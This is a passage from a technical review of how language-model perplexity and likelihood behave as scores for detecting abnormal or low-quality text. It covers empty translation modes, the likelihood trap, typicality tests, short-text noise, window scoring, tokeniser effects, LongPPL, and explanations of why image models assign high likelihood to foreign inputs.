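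This explains why empty modes were more common for longer sentences. A longer sentence has more acceptable translations, so each gets a smaller share of the probability, while there is only one empty translation. Yoshida and colleagues checked this with a Chinese–English translation model. As the source sentence got longer, the probability of an empty translation fell, but too slowly to offset the growing number of alternatives, so empty modes became more common.

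They also ran exact searches on models that were not built for translation. The mode was empty for 28.7% of inputs to a story-writing version of GPT-2 and for 70.7% of 1,000 instructions given to Meta's LLaMA-7B. The rate was lower for Alpaca (16%) and Guanaco (7.7%), two versions of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on data that always included a full response. LLaMA's non-empty modes were mostly answers to factual questions with one correct answer, although some just repeated the prompt. For the translation and story models, the most probable outputs of a fixed length, up to 12 tokens, were nearly always fluent if the length left room for a complete sentence.

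These results are consistent with the contamination argument, but they don't rule out that models are also biased toward short output. Yoshida and colleagues do not suggest that existing models fit their data perfectly.

With a different kind of noise, the most probable text can be better than normal text. Suppose each word in a collection of 100-word stories has a one in ten chance of being misspelt. A typical story then has about ten errors, and only about one in 38,000 has none, yet the most probable story is error-free. A test that flags unusually high probability would flag that correctly spelt story.

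### Human ratings and the likelihood trap

In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) measured how people's judgements of a text change with its likelihood. They gave the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 the first 20 words of existing texts and collected 30-token continuations with a wide range of likelihoods. A pool of 146 crowdworkers rated 100 of these continuations on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality".

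Ratings rose with log-likelihood up to about −58, or 1.9 nats of surprise per token, and then fell. The researchers called this the likelihood trap. Their examples include three continuations of a sentence about a company's phone menu:

| Continuation | Log-likelihood | Average surprise per token |
|---|---|---|
| Names and fragments without meaning | −229 | 7.6 |
| A reasonable sentence about calling the company | −86 | 2.9 |
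| The prompt repeated | −23 | 0.8 |

Fewer than 0.5% of the model's own samples had a log-likelihood above the turning point, so the trap involves text the model rarely generates. The experiment was small, and the curve averages over different prompts. When the researchers used the turning point as a fixed cutoff, it removed almost no samples for some prompts and nearly half for others. A low score can therefore be normal for one prompt and abnormal for another, which is a problem for any filter with a single lower limit.

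*Locally Typical Sampling*, a paper on text generation, explains why high-probability text can be dull or repetitive. It bases the explanation on the idea that people try to communicate efficiently while keeping misunderstandings rare.

### What a model expects of its own long texts

The coin's entropy is the same at every toss, but a language model's uncertainty changes from token to token. It is low after "the United States of" and high at the start of a new paragraph. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai, 2025) proved a version of the coin result that allows for these changes.

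At position n, the model has a distribution $p_n$ over possible next tokens. That distribution has its own entropy, $H(p_n)$. The actual surprise at the position may be higher or lower than this entropy, but over a long text that the model has sampled itself, the differences average out:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big(-\log p_n(y_n) - H(p_n)\Big) \;\to\; 0$$

The average of the first term is the logarithm of perplexity, so as a generated text gets longer, its log-perplexity converges to the average entropy of the model's predictions along that text. The proof requires a limit on how surprising any one token can be, but the tokens don't have to be independent. If the surprise at each position has a standard deviation of 2 nats, for example, the average difference has a standard deviation of 0.2 nats over 100 tokens and 0.02 over 10,000.

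Mudireddy and colleagues tested the result on GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, drawing each token from the 100 most probable candidates. In all the texts they plotted, the log-perplexity stayed within two standard deviations of the average entropy. When they used Llama to score text it had not generated, a magazine article and a text by a different AI model had perplexities several standard deviations too high. Excerpts from *Alice in Wonderland* and *The Great Gatsby* were several standard deviations too low, because Llama had memorised them. These are only a few examples, and they did not measure error rates.

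All the human-written texts fell outside the typical range, some above it and some below. The convergence result describes text that a model generates, so it cannot by itself define the normal range for human writing. It also doesn't guarantee quality. Some of the very long generated texts met the condition despite being repetitive or ungrammatical, because surprise and entropy can both be low during a loop.

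### Testing for scores that are too low

The typical set suggests a two-sided test, which flags a text if its average surprise is far from the usual value in either direction. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, built such a test for the image models that had given house numbers a higher likelihood than their own training photographs. It works on groups of images:

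1. Compute the model's average surprise on its training images, as an estimate of the entropy.
2. Draw many random groups of M images from normal data held out of training, and record how far each group's average surprise is from that estimate.
3. Set the threshold at a distance that 99% of these groups stay within.
4. Flag a new group if its average is further away than the threshold, whether above or below.

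For the first step, the researchers also tried images generated by the model, as the theory would suggest. Training images gave markedly better detection.

| Model and training images | Images tested | Flagged, groups of 2 | Groups of 10 | Groups of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 (normal) | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, clothing | Handwritten digits | 14% | 100% | 100% |
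| Glow, clothing | Letters | 8% | 69% | 100% |
| PixelCNN, clothing | Clothing (normal) | 3% | 4% | 5% |
| PixelCNN, clothing | Letters | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The test detected the house numbers that a one-sided filter would have accepted, but it was reliable only on groups of about ten. A filter that checks a single message has no group to average over.

PixelCNN gave the letters almost the same range of likelihoods as the clothing, so the test flagged letters even less often than clothing. Larger groups did not help. A Glow model trained on celebrity faces gave CIFAR-10 photographs an average likelihood closer to that of its training data than it gave new faces, so no threshold on the average could flag the photographs without also flagging the new faces.

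Abnormal text can also get an ordinary score by accident. Suppose normal prose averages 3 nats of surprise per token, and a filter accepts anything from 2.2 to 3.8 nats, a perplexity of about 9 to 45. A single copy of the random string averages 10 nats, far above the range, and ten copies average 1.045, below it. But three copies average 3.37 nats and four average 2.54, so the filter accepts both, because the predictable later copies offset the improbable first one in the average.

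A lower limit on perplexity also rejects harmless predictable text, such as form letters and well-known passages. Some people who prepare training data accept this and remove text at both ends of the perplexity range.

### Two kinds of bad text with a normal average

In *Open CDLM*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed the same kind of cancellation across a collection of texts. They studied diffusion language models, which refine a numerical representation of a passage in steps and then convert it into tokens. Researchers often judge these models by generative perplexity, which is the perplexity of the output under a separate scoring model (here GPT-2 Large), and sample entropy, which measures how varied the tokens within each text are. Sample entropy depends only on how often each token occurs, so shuffling a text doesn't change it.

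The researchers took 512 real web texts of 1,024 tokens each as a reference. They built an equally large collection of damaged texts. In 205 of these, a passage started again partway through, and the other 307 joined fragments from unrelated sources, such as American football instructions followed by a guide to image editing.

| Collection | Generative perplexity | Sample entropy in nats |
|---|---|---|
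| Real web texts | 15.14 | 5.443 |
| 205 repeated texts | 4.14 | 5.118 |
| 307 stitched texts | 22.16 | 5.650 |
| Both damaged groups together | 11.32 | 5.437 |

The mixture had 25.3% lower perplexity than the real texts, which researchers would normally read as an improvement, while sample entropy changed by only 0.1%. A second version with 1,024 texts gave almost the same result. A two-sided test on the collection's perplexity might flag the mixture's 11.32 as too low, but a mixture of about 23% repeated texts and 77% stitched ones would pass, because its perplexity would match the real value of 15.14. Its sample entropy would be less than 2% too high.

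Scoring each text separately would help here, since the repeated texts have much lower perplexity on average than the real ones. It would not help with another collection, one real passage copied 512 times, because nothing was wrong with any individual text. That collection had a perplexity of 6.43 and a higher sample entropy than the reference. Jiang and colleagues also proved that, for any collection of equally long texts, some weighted mix of at most three of them has exactly the same two averages. They propose instead comparing the whole distribution of texts, using GPT-2 Large's internal representations. In the larger version of the experiment, this method gave 0.029 for the damaged mixture and 0.000 for a second set of real texts.

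## What averaging over tokens hides

Perplexity reduces a whole text to one average. As a result, short texts of the same kind can have very different perplexities, and a few bizarre tokens barely change the perplexity of a long text.

### Short texts give noisy scores

Surprise varies widely from token to token. Suppose its mean and standard deviation are both 3 nats, and the tokens are independent. The average over N tokens then typically differs from the long-run mean by about 3/√N nats, the standard error. For 25 tokens this is 0.6 nats, which multiplies or divides perplexity by 1.8. For 400 tokens it is 0.15 nats, a factor of 1.16.

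| Tokens in the text | Standard error in nats | Perplexity within one standard error | Normal texts with perplexity above 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.60 | 11.0 to 36.6 | about 6% |
| 100 | 0.30 | 14.9 to 27.1 | about 0.1% |
| 400 | 0.15 | 17.3 to 23.3 | practically none |

The last column assumes that the averages follow a bell curve. With a threshold of 50, a filter would flag about one in 16 normal 25-token messages and almost no normal 400-token texts, even though both come from the same source. The filter would do even worse on real short texts because their early tokens have little context, as Wang and colleagues found with Wikipedia passages.

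Neighbouring tokens also tend to be easy or hard together, so 400 real tokens carry less information than 400 independent ones, and the true standard error is larger than the formula gives. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, recorded a reasoning model's confidence, measured by how concentrated its predictions were, at every token of 8,000 solutions to mathematics problems. Most of the variation came from slow drifts rather than jumps between adjacent tokens. The study used one small model, and this measure of confidence is related to surprise but not the same, so the drift in perplexity may be weaker or stronger.

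Mudireddy and colleagues compare a text's log-perplexity with the model's average entropy over the same tokens. For model-generated text, this removes much of the problem, because a hard-to-predict stretch raises both numbers. The chance that the remaining difference exceeds k standard deviations is at most 1/k², which is at most one in nine for three standard deviations.

### Short oddities in long texts

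Suppose a 500-token text averages 3 nats per token except for ten strange tokens at 9 nats each. The average is

$$\frac{490 \times 3 + 10 \times 9}{500} = 3.12 \text{ nats}$$

The ten strange tokens raise the perplexity from 20.1 to only 22.6. This shift of 0.12 nats is smaller than the standard error for a text of this length, 0.13 nats, so it can't be distinguished from the ordinary variation between normal texts. A filter with a threshold of 50 would flag the text only if it contained about 76 such tokens. In a 50-token message, the same ten tokens would give a perplexity of 67, and the filter would catch them.

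One remedy is to score short stretches separately. Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026), in *Surprise Masking*, used this method at OpenAI to find private information in training data:

1. Divide the text into windows, such as every run of four consecutive tokens or every line of code. Windows may overlap.
2. Compute the average surprise of the tokens in each window, still using all the earlier text as context.
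3. Flag every window whose average reaches a threshold.
4. Optionally, mark a token only if several flagged windows contain it.

A ten-token window that covers exactly the strange tokens in the example has an average of 9 nats, a perplexity of about 8,100.

Scoring windows separately raises more false alarms, because scores for short windows are noisy and a long document has many of them. Suppose a normal ten-token window exceeds the threshold once in 1,000 times. A normal 500-token text has 50 separate windows, so the chance of at least one false alarm is 4.9%. For a 5,000-token text it is 39%. Keeping the rate at 1% for the longer text would require a threshold that normal windows exceed only about twice in 100,000 times, which would miss milder oddities.

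Mallappa found this length effect in DeepConf, which scores a model's solution by its least confident window of 2,048 tokens. In solutions to competition problems, the lowest window average fell by 0.74 as the portion examined grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens. It fell by only 0.15 when Mallappa shuffled the tokens of the same solutions, so slow drift accounts for most of the drop. After correcting for length, the score distinguished right solutions from wrong ones no better than guessing, with AUROCs of 0.49 and 0.52 on two sets of problems. A filter that scores a text by its worst window therefore needs a threshold that depends on length.

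False alarms are a bigger problem when the target is rare. Tyagi and colleagues tested four-token windows on computer code containing passwords and other credentials. The AUROC was 0.90, but the F1 score was 0.47. F1 is high only if a detector finds most targets and most of its flags are right, and any single threshold masked too much ordinary code. In a hypothetical file of 10,000 characters, 100 of which belong to credentials, a detection rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 2% would give 80 correct flags and 198 wrong ones, for an F1 of 0.42.

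Results also depended heavily on what was being detected. For useless lines of code that an attacker had inserted, with each line scored as its own window, the AUROC was 0.99. For fabricated citations, each scored whole, it was 0.50, no better than chance. An invented reference has plausible names and standard formatting, so its perplexity is no higher than a real one's.

The narrowest possible window is a single token, which brings its own errors. Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Lowest Span Confidence*, looked for false statements in model answers. They point out that perplexity over the whole answer can dilute a short error, while the least probable token may be a rare but correct name. Their compromise averages the probabilities of neighbouring pairs of words and keeps the lowest average. These are the AUROCs for answers by Llama-2-7B to four sets of questions, using one of the study's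 two measures of correctness:

| Score | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | SQuAD | CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the whole answer | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Least probable token | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Least confident pair of words | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

On SQuAD and CoQA, wrong answers usually had lower perplexity than right ones, and both local scores corrected this. On the other two datasets, the choice of score made almost no difference.

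### Why a threshold does not transfer between models

Qiao and colleagues chose words rather than tokens because a fixed number of tokens covers different amounts of text in different models. The same problem affects perplexity. Suppose two models give a 1,000-byte text exactly the same probability, for a total surprise of 700 nats. The first model's tokeniser splits the text into 250 tokens, and the second's splits it into 200. The averages are 2.8 and 3.5 nats per token, so the perplexities are 16.4 and 33.1. A filter with a threshold of 25 would accept the text with the first model and flag it with the second, even though both give it the same probability.

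The usual correction divides the total surprise by the number of bytes in the text, which gives both models a score of 1.01 bits per byte. Researchers commonly view this measure as directly comparable across tokenisers, and *Objective vs. Search* (2026) describes it that way. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, dispute this view using models that have learned nothing and give every token in the vocabulary the same probability.

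A model that has learned nothing and gives every token equal probability has a perplexity equal to its vocabulary size, so a model with 256 tokens appears far better than one with 50,000. Bits per byte do not remove the difference, because a larger vocabulary needs fewer tokens per byte but more bits per token, and the two effects don't cancel. On English web text, the score for such models was lowest with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. Two published tokenisers with 200,000 tokens each differed by 0.88 bits per byte, also with models that had learned nothing. Bits per byte correctly compare the probabilities two models assign to the same text, but part of any gap may come from the tokeniser rather than from what the model has learned.

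Even with the same tokeniser, a larger model or one trained on more relevant data will usually give lower perplexities. If a company replaces the scoring model and keeps the old threshold, the filter may catch fewer of its targets even though the texts haven't changed. *Ask a Local* (2025) compares several models' scores on answers to the same question. To correct for differences between models, it rescales each model's scores on the question to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then applies the same adjustment to that model's scores on the answer. The calculation leaves out up to five tokens at the start of the question because their perplexities are often high. For a filter with one scoring model, the simplest safeguard is to reset the threshold using that model's scores on normal texts of similar length.

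### Long documents and the tokens that need distant context

Averaging over tokens also misleads researchers who use perplexity to check whether a model can handle long documents. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* that LLaMA2, which can take in only 4,096 tokens, had perplexity comparable to that of models built for much longer texts. Nearby words are enough to predict most tokens, so the average mainly reflects local prediction.

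Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, proposed averaging only over the tokens that need distant context. An evaluator model scores each token twice, once with the full preceding text and once with a context cut to 4,096 tokens. A token x counts as a key token if

$$\log p(x \mid \text{full}) - \log p(x \mid \text{short}) > 2 \quad\text{and}\quad \log p(x \mid \text{full}) > -2$$

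The first condition requires the distant text to make the token at least 7.4 times as probable. The second removes tokens that remain hard to predict even with that text, with a probability below about 13.5%. The new measure, LongPPL, is the tested model's perplexity on the key tokens alone.

Fang and colleagues computed both measures on 50 government reports of up to 32,000 tokens and compared them with the models' scores on three long-document benchmarks. Lower perplexity should go with higher benchmark scores, so a good measure has a correlation near −1 with those scores.

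| Measure | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | −0.11 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| LongPPL | −0.97 | −0.85 | −0.83 |

*Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026), using a similar selection rule, found that key tokens made up only 1.42% of the tokens in 10,000 long government reports. If a model's surprise rose by 3 nats on every key token, its average surprise over all tokens would rise by just 0.043 nats and its perplexity by about 4%.

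Selecting so few tokens brings back the sampling error of short texts. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) excludes documents with fewer than ten key tokens because their LongPPL sometimes became extremely large. The method also helps little when texts are short. In *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026), two versions of LongPPL had rank correlations of 0.60 and 0.62 in a comparison of reasoning strategies, while ordinary perplexity had 0.82. LongPPL therefore fixes a specific use of perplexity and can't be expected to identify abnormal text in general.

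### A wrong copy with almost the same perplexity

Fang and colleagues blamed the averaging rather than the likelihood itself. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) proved a result that supports this explanation, although they also found fault with the likelihood. In their task, a model receives a string of zeros and ones followed by a stop symbol and must copy the string exactly.

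The proof covers decoder-only Transformers, in which each prediction depends only on earlier tokens. The vectors that tell the model where each token stands must stay below a fixed size, a condition called compact position embeddings. The common rotary and sinusoidal methods satisfy it, according to Pasten, Urrutia and colleagues (2025), in *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models*. The model must also use greedy decoding, which means that it always outputs the most probable symbol. The argument then runs as follows:

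1. Take an endless string of bits and assume that the model copies every opening stretch of it correctly, giving each right bit a probability of at least 1 − γ.
2. Cut the string at a great length N and flip one bit to make a second string. The longer the strings, the smaller the share of positions where they differ.
3. By a theorem of Pasten and colleagues, the model's predictions for two such inputs are nearly identical if that share is small enough and the inputs end in the same symbol.
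4. Given the second string, the model therefore outputs the first one, which is wrong at the flipped bit.
5. Only that bit has a high surprise. Dividing by N makes its contribution as small as one likes, so the second string's log-perplexity falls below −log(1 − γ) plus any chosen margin.

Suppose the model gives each correct bit a probability of 0.999 and the flipped bit a probability of 0.001. At 1,000 bits, the correctly copied string has a perplexity of 1.001 and the wrongly copied one has a perplexity of 1.008. If the model copies the first string with complete certainty, the log-perplexity of the wrongly copied strings tends to zero as they get longer.

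Veličković and colleagues checked this on a small Transformer trained to copy and on Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google. They used two strings, one all 0s and the other all 0s except for a 1 at the end. As the strings got longer, their log-perplexities converged, while the probability of copying the second string correctly collapsed. The Gemma results were noisy because the model sometimes predicted the end of its answer too early, but the overall trends matched the theory.

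The paper's second argument, which doesn't depend on length, is that the model with lower perplexity can be the less accurate one. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions, each always with the same confidence. The first is right 80% of the time and 80% confident, so its perplexity is 1.65. The second is right 85% of the time but 99% confident, and its perplexity is 2.01 because confident errors raise perplexity sharply. At that confidence, it would need an accuracy of about 89% to match the first model's perplexity.

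Veličković and colleagues trained a model on strings of up to 16 bits to tell whether a string has an odd number of ones, and saved about 50 versions during training. On new strings of similar length, versions with lower perplexity tended to be more accurate (a correlation of −0.94). On 128-bit strings the correlation was positive, meaning higher perplexity went with higher accuracy, and the most accurate version had one of the worst perplexities.

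These results concern using perplexity to choose between models on tasks with a right answer. A detector uses one model to score an unknown text, so neither result gives its error rate. The copying theorem does imply that two long texts can differ in a token that matters and still have almost the same perplexity, which is an extreme form of the dilution problem. However, it proves only that such texts exist, not how often they occur. The string with the flipped bit is also not abnormal, since it is as valid an input as the other. The theorem doesn't rule out detection by token-level scores either. When the model is confident, the flipped bit has a very high surprise, so a filter that checks single tokens could find it.

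### Whether the right tokens cause the difference

Even when perplexity is correctly higher for an abnormal text than for a normal one, the difference may come from tokens that have little to do with the abnormality. In *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026) tested this with pairs of sentences that differ in one or a few words, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". They call the differing words pivotal tokens.

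Each prompt contained both sentences, with labels such as "grammatical" and "ungrammatical". One version of the prompt labelled them correctly, and the other swapped the sentences, so the labels were wrong. The researchers matched the tokens across the two versions, added up the absolute differences in their perplexity and calculated the pivotal tokens' share of the total. They did this with four open models of 3 to 7 billion parameters.

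Pivotal tokens usually contributed more than other tokens to the difference in score between the two versions of a sentence. But they explained at most about half of that difference in the tests of pronoun agreement, stereotypes, and whether a noun can name a living thing. The final full stop accounted for part of the rest, especially in the stereotype test. In a test of ambiguous sentences, the pivotal tokens sometimes explained the whole difference. Models could be highly accurate without showing the expected pattern, so high accuracy did not mean that the pivotal tokens had determined the score.

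The design probably makes the pivotal share look smaller than it would in separate sentences, because swapping the sentences changes the context of nearly every token, and whichever sentence comes second is easier to predict because most of it has just appeared. Prins and colleagues also measured each token by the inverse of its probability instead of the logarithm, which gives very improbable tokens far more weight than they have in a text's overall perplexity. Halving a token's probability always adds 0.69 nats of surprise, but on their scale a fall from 0.002 to 0.001 adds 500 and a fall from 0.5 to 0.25 adds 2. The percentages therefore don't apply directly to a perplexity filter, but its developers can make a similar check by listing the tokens that pushed a flagged text over the threshold.

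## Which explanations of the image-model failure apply to text

Researchers have proposed four main explanations for why image models gave pictures of house numbers a higher likelihood than their own training photographs. These explanations may not apply to text, because the failure depends on the kind of data. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) trained flow models similar to Glow on 47 tabular datasets and rarely found the failure. Likelihood had an average AUROC of 0.86, the best of the 14 methods they compared. They counted a failure only where most rival methods did clearly better, which excluded datasets that were hard for every method.

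Kim and colleagues attribute the difference between tables and images to size and correlation. Most of the tables had fewer than 100 columns, whereas a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values and neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. By this reasoning, a long text should behave more like an image than a table, because it has hundreds of tokens that depend on one another. They did not test this. They scored embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise a text, and obtained an AUROC of 0.76 for news articles and 0.50 for film reviews, but the likelihood of an embedding differs from the probability of a string of tokens.

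### Low entropy

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem attribute the failure to the low entropy of simple images. Their analysis also covers discrete data, so it predicts the same failure for very predictable text.

In *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, Kim and Yoon (2026) raised the entropy of images of house numbers by adding random noise to the pixels. With very little noise, Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 or on celebrity faces still failed to detect the house numbers as abnormal. As the noise increased, the AUROC rose to almost 1. This fits the entropy explanation, although noise probably also makes the images less like the training data. Kim and Yoon point out that loss of content can't be the whole cause, because replacing images with a uniform colour also removes content but makes the failure worse.

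The closest equivalent in text is repetition. A source that prints each random string ten times has much lower entropy per token than one that prints each string once, because the first copy determines the other nine. When Xu and colleagues repeated random strings, the probability of the tokens rose, as the entropy explanation predicts.

For other kinds of text, the only argument is based on measured differences in entropy. *Entropy in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated entropy per word at about 1.26 for spoken American English, 0.72 for written, and around 0.6 for text from language models. These values are extrapolated from short contexts, so the ranking is probably more reliable than the numbers. They show that sources differ in entropy, but not that this difference determines which source a model assigns higher probability to.

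Settling that would require measuring entropy and divergence separately. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) estimates the entropy of a collection of texts at 0.71 bits per byte, the lowest average surprise that any of many models achieves on it. A divergence of 0.1 bits per byte is about a seventh of that, so a fairly small difference in entropy between two sources could outweigh it. But the estimate is an upper bound, and it is close only if at least one model predicts the source well, which is doubtful for unfamiliar text. The scoring model's own entropy is not a safe substitute because, according to *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026), it can drift arbitrarily far from the true entropy even when the model fits the source closely.

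### Misestimated probabilities

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath attribute the failure to the models instead. They assume that the source of the CIFAR-10 photographs would never produce an image of a house number. The correct probability of such an image is then zero, so a perfect model would detect every one.

A very small error is enough to cause the failure. In one example, a source produces a million normal items with equal probability and never produces any of 10,000 foreign items. A model wrongly assigns 1% of the total probability to the foreign items, spread evenly. Each foreign item then has a probability of one in a million, and each normal item has slightly less, 0.99 in a million. The foreign items therefore rank higher, although the model's average surprise on normal items has risen by only 0.01 nats. With 100 foreign items, an error of 0.0001 nats would be enough. The items are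 discrete, so the argument applies unchanged to strings of tokens.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath also reject the explanation based on typical sets, which holds that each house number is probable under the true source but house numbers as a group are rare. If the CIFAR-10 source could produce house numbers, no detector could perfectly separate them from CIFAR-10 images. They also consider the choice of set arbitrary. For 100 tosses of the coin that lands heads three times in four, one sequence with 75 heads can be removed from the typical set and replaced with the all-heads sequence. The new set is the same size and slightly more probable, but all heads now counts as normal and the removed sequence as abnormal. A two-sided test may still work in practice, but they suggest that it does so by correcting for the model's errors.

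If misestimation is the cause, better models should in principle solve the problem, but fitting normal data more closely is not enough. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) found that, with a score computed layer by layer, partly trained image models mostly detected foreign images better than fully trained ones. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath trained a version of PixelCNN to give foreign images low probability, and its likelihoods on normal images did not get worse. Models without the flaw therefore exist, but ordinary training does not seem to produce them.

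The assumption that the sources never overlap is less convincing for text. A newspaper could print a tide notice, and a large collection of web pages can contain almost anything, including looping gibberish. The correct probability of such texts is therefore small but not zero.

LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, tested directly whether language models misestimate probabilities. Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so they trained a GPT-2 model on 1.5 million web sentences and treated its output as an artificial language whose probabilities they could compute exactly. They then trained new models on samples of this language and compared the new models' probabilities with the exact ones.

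The new models gave unseen sentences from the language too little probability, especially rare sentences. Training on 30 million sentences reduced the error, but the error levelled off above zero. The researchers also damaged sentences with up to 30 random edits, swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens. After enough edits, the models gave the damaged sentences too much probability, as they did with random sequences.

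This experiment shows that language models make the kind of error the explanation requires, but not that the error makes damaged text more probable than ordinary text. Suppose an ordinary sentence has a true log-likelihood of −40 and a damaged one −200, and the model gives them −45 and −170. The model underestimates the ordinary sentence and overestimates the damaged one, as LeBrun and colleagues found, but still gives the ordinary sentence a far higher probability. For text, the claim that misestimation makes abnormal text look normal has therefore been argued but not demonstrated. It also explains repetition poorly, since a high probability for another copy can be correct once a text already contains several.

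### High density in a tiny region

Kamkari and colleagues ask why the image models never generate the foreign images they score so highly. For continuous data, the probability of a region is roughly its density times its volume, so a region can have a very high density and almost no probability if it is small enough.

They illustrate this with a model of points in three dimensions. The normal points spread widely, with a standard deviation σ, in two directions and narrowly, with a standard deviation ε, in the third. The foreign points spread widely in only one direction, and the model gives them a total probability of δ. The density at the centre of the foreign region exceeds that at the centre of the normal region when roughly

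$$\varepsilon < \sigma\delta$$

With σ = 1, δ = 0.001 and ε = 0.0001, the density is about ten times as high in the foreign region, but only one sample in 1,000 comes from there. An image's local intrinsic dimension is the number of directions in which it can vary while staying in such a region. Kamkari and colleagues added a second threshold that flags images whose local intrinsic dimension is low. For a flow model trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers, this raised the AUROC from 0.06 to 0.94.

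They agree with Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath that the two sources do not overlap, but doubt that poor fit is the cause. A model can't misfit its own output, yet their models also gave foreign images higher likelihoods than images the models had generated themselves.

The geometric part of this explanation has no direct equivalent in text. A string has no volume that could shrink while its probability stays high, so a model that gives a string a probability of 0.01 will generate it about once in 100 tries. The counting argument, that individually probable strings can be rare as a group, does apply to text. Stahlberg and Byrne's empty translations are experimental evidence that a bad output can be the most probable one. The method based on local intrinsic dimension works only with flow and diffusion models, and Kamkari and colleagues tested it only on images, so there is no evidence for it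 in text.

Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, favour a fourth explanation, that likelihood computed from pixels mostly reflects low-level features such as colour, texture and background, which foreign images can share with the training images. The evidence that a similar explanation applies to text is only a correlation. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, found that legal sentences shared more single words with a translation model's training data than any other test set did, and that the perplexity of the legal sentences' translations had an AUROC of only 0.39.

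### Why a string's probability does not depend on coordinates

A density is probability per unit of some scale, so it changes when the scale changes. If an invertible function f converts a value x to a new scale, the new density is

$$p_{\text{new}}(f(x)) = \frac{p_{\text{old}}(x)}{|f'(x)|}$$

Suppose a pixel's brightness x lies between 0 and 1 and has a density of 2x, so bright pixels are more common. Recording x² or x³ instead of x loses no information, but it changes the densities:

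| Brightness x | Density when recorded as x | As x² | As x³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 6.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The same dark pixel has the lower density on the first scale and the higher density on the last. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, proved that a suitable change of coordinates can produce almost any ranking of densities. Even a perfect density model therefore cannot identify abnormal inputs by density alone. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath reply that a density of zero remains zero in any coordinates, so the problem disappears if foreign inputs never overlap with normal ones.

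A string of tokens has a probability rather than a probability density, so replacing each token with a unique number leaves the string's probability unchanged. Le Lan and Dinh accept that their proof does not apply directly to discrete data, but point out that choices such as tokenization can have a similar effect. For example, converting text to lower case merges distinct strings, and their probabilities add up.

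Averaging per token makes the score depend on the encoding again, which can even reverse a ranking. Suppose two models both give text A a total surprise of 120 nats and text B 140 nats. If the first model's tokeniser splits A into 30 tokens and B into 40, A has the higher perplexity, 54.6 against 33.1. If the second model's tokeniser splits A into 40 tokens and B into 35, B has the higher perplexity, 54.6 against 20.1.

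However, being discrete does not protect text from the failure seen in image models. PixelCNN assigns probabilities to discrete colour values, so a change of coordinates cannot explain why it also assigned higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to its training photographs.

### Copying, length and errors in both directions

A language model adapts to the text in its context, so repeating a string lowers the string's perplexity, as experiments with random tokens have shown. PixelCNN also predicts each value from earlier ones, so the difference between language models and image models is partly one of degree, but Glow does not process an image in sequence.

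Texts also vary greatly in length, whereas all the images in one of these tests have the same number of colour values. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, report what looks like an extreme form of the image failure. When they treated long newsgroup posts as normal and short sentences from film reviews as foreign, the total likelihood under Llama 2 had an AUROC of 0.008. They attribute this to the length of the posts, so the result is poor evidence for any of the four explanations. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) uses perplexity instead of total likelihood to avoid this bias.

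Unusual text also often has high perplexity, as the original proposal for detecting unfamiliar inputs assumed. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) used a simple model that predicts each token from the two before it, and found much higher perplexity on test texts chosen to be unfamiliar than on training texts. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) uses perplexity to measure how unfamiliar a statement is to a model, and its main findings held when it used the frequency of short word sequences instead.

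Ren and colleagues found both outcomes with a single model they had trained to summarise BBC news articles. They measured the perplexity of its summaries. For stories from Reddit, the AUROC was 0.91, so high perplexity was a good sign of unfamiliar input. For articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, it was 0.42, slightly worse than guessing. Flagging low perplexity instead would raise the second figure to 0.58 but cut the first to 0.09.

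## Detecting unfamiliar inputs from their likelihood

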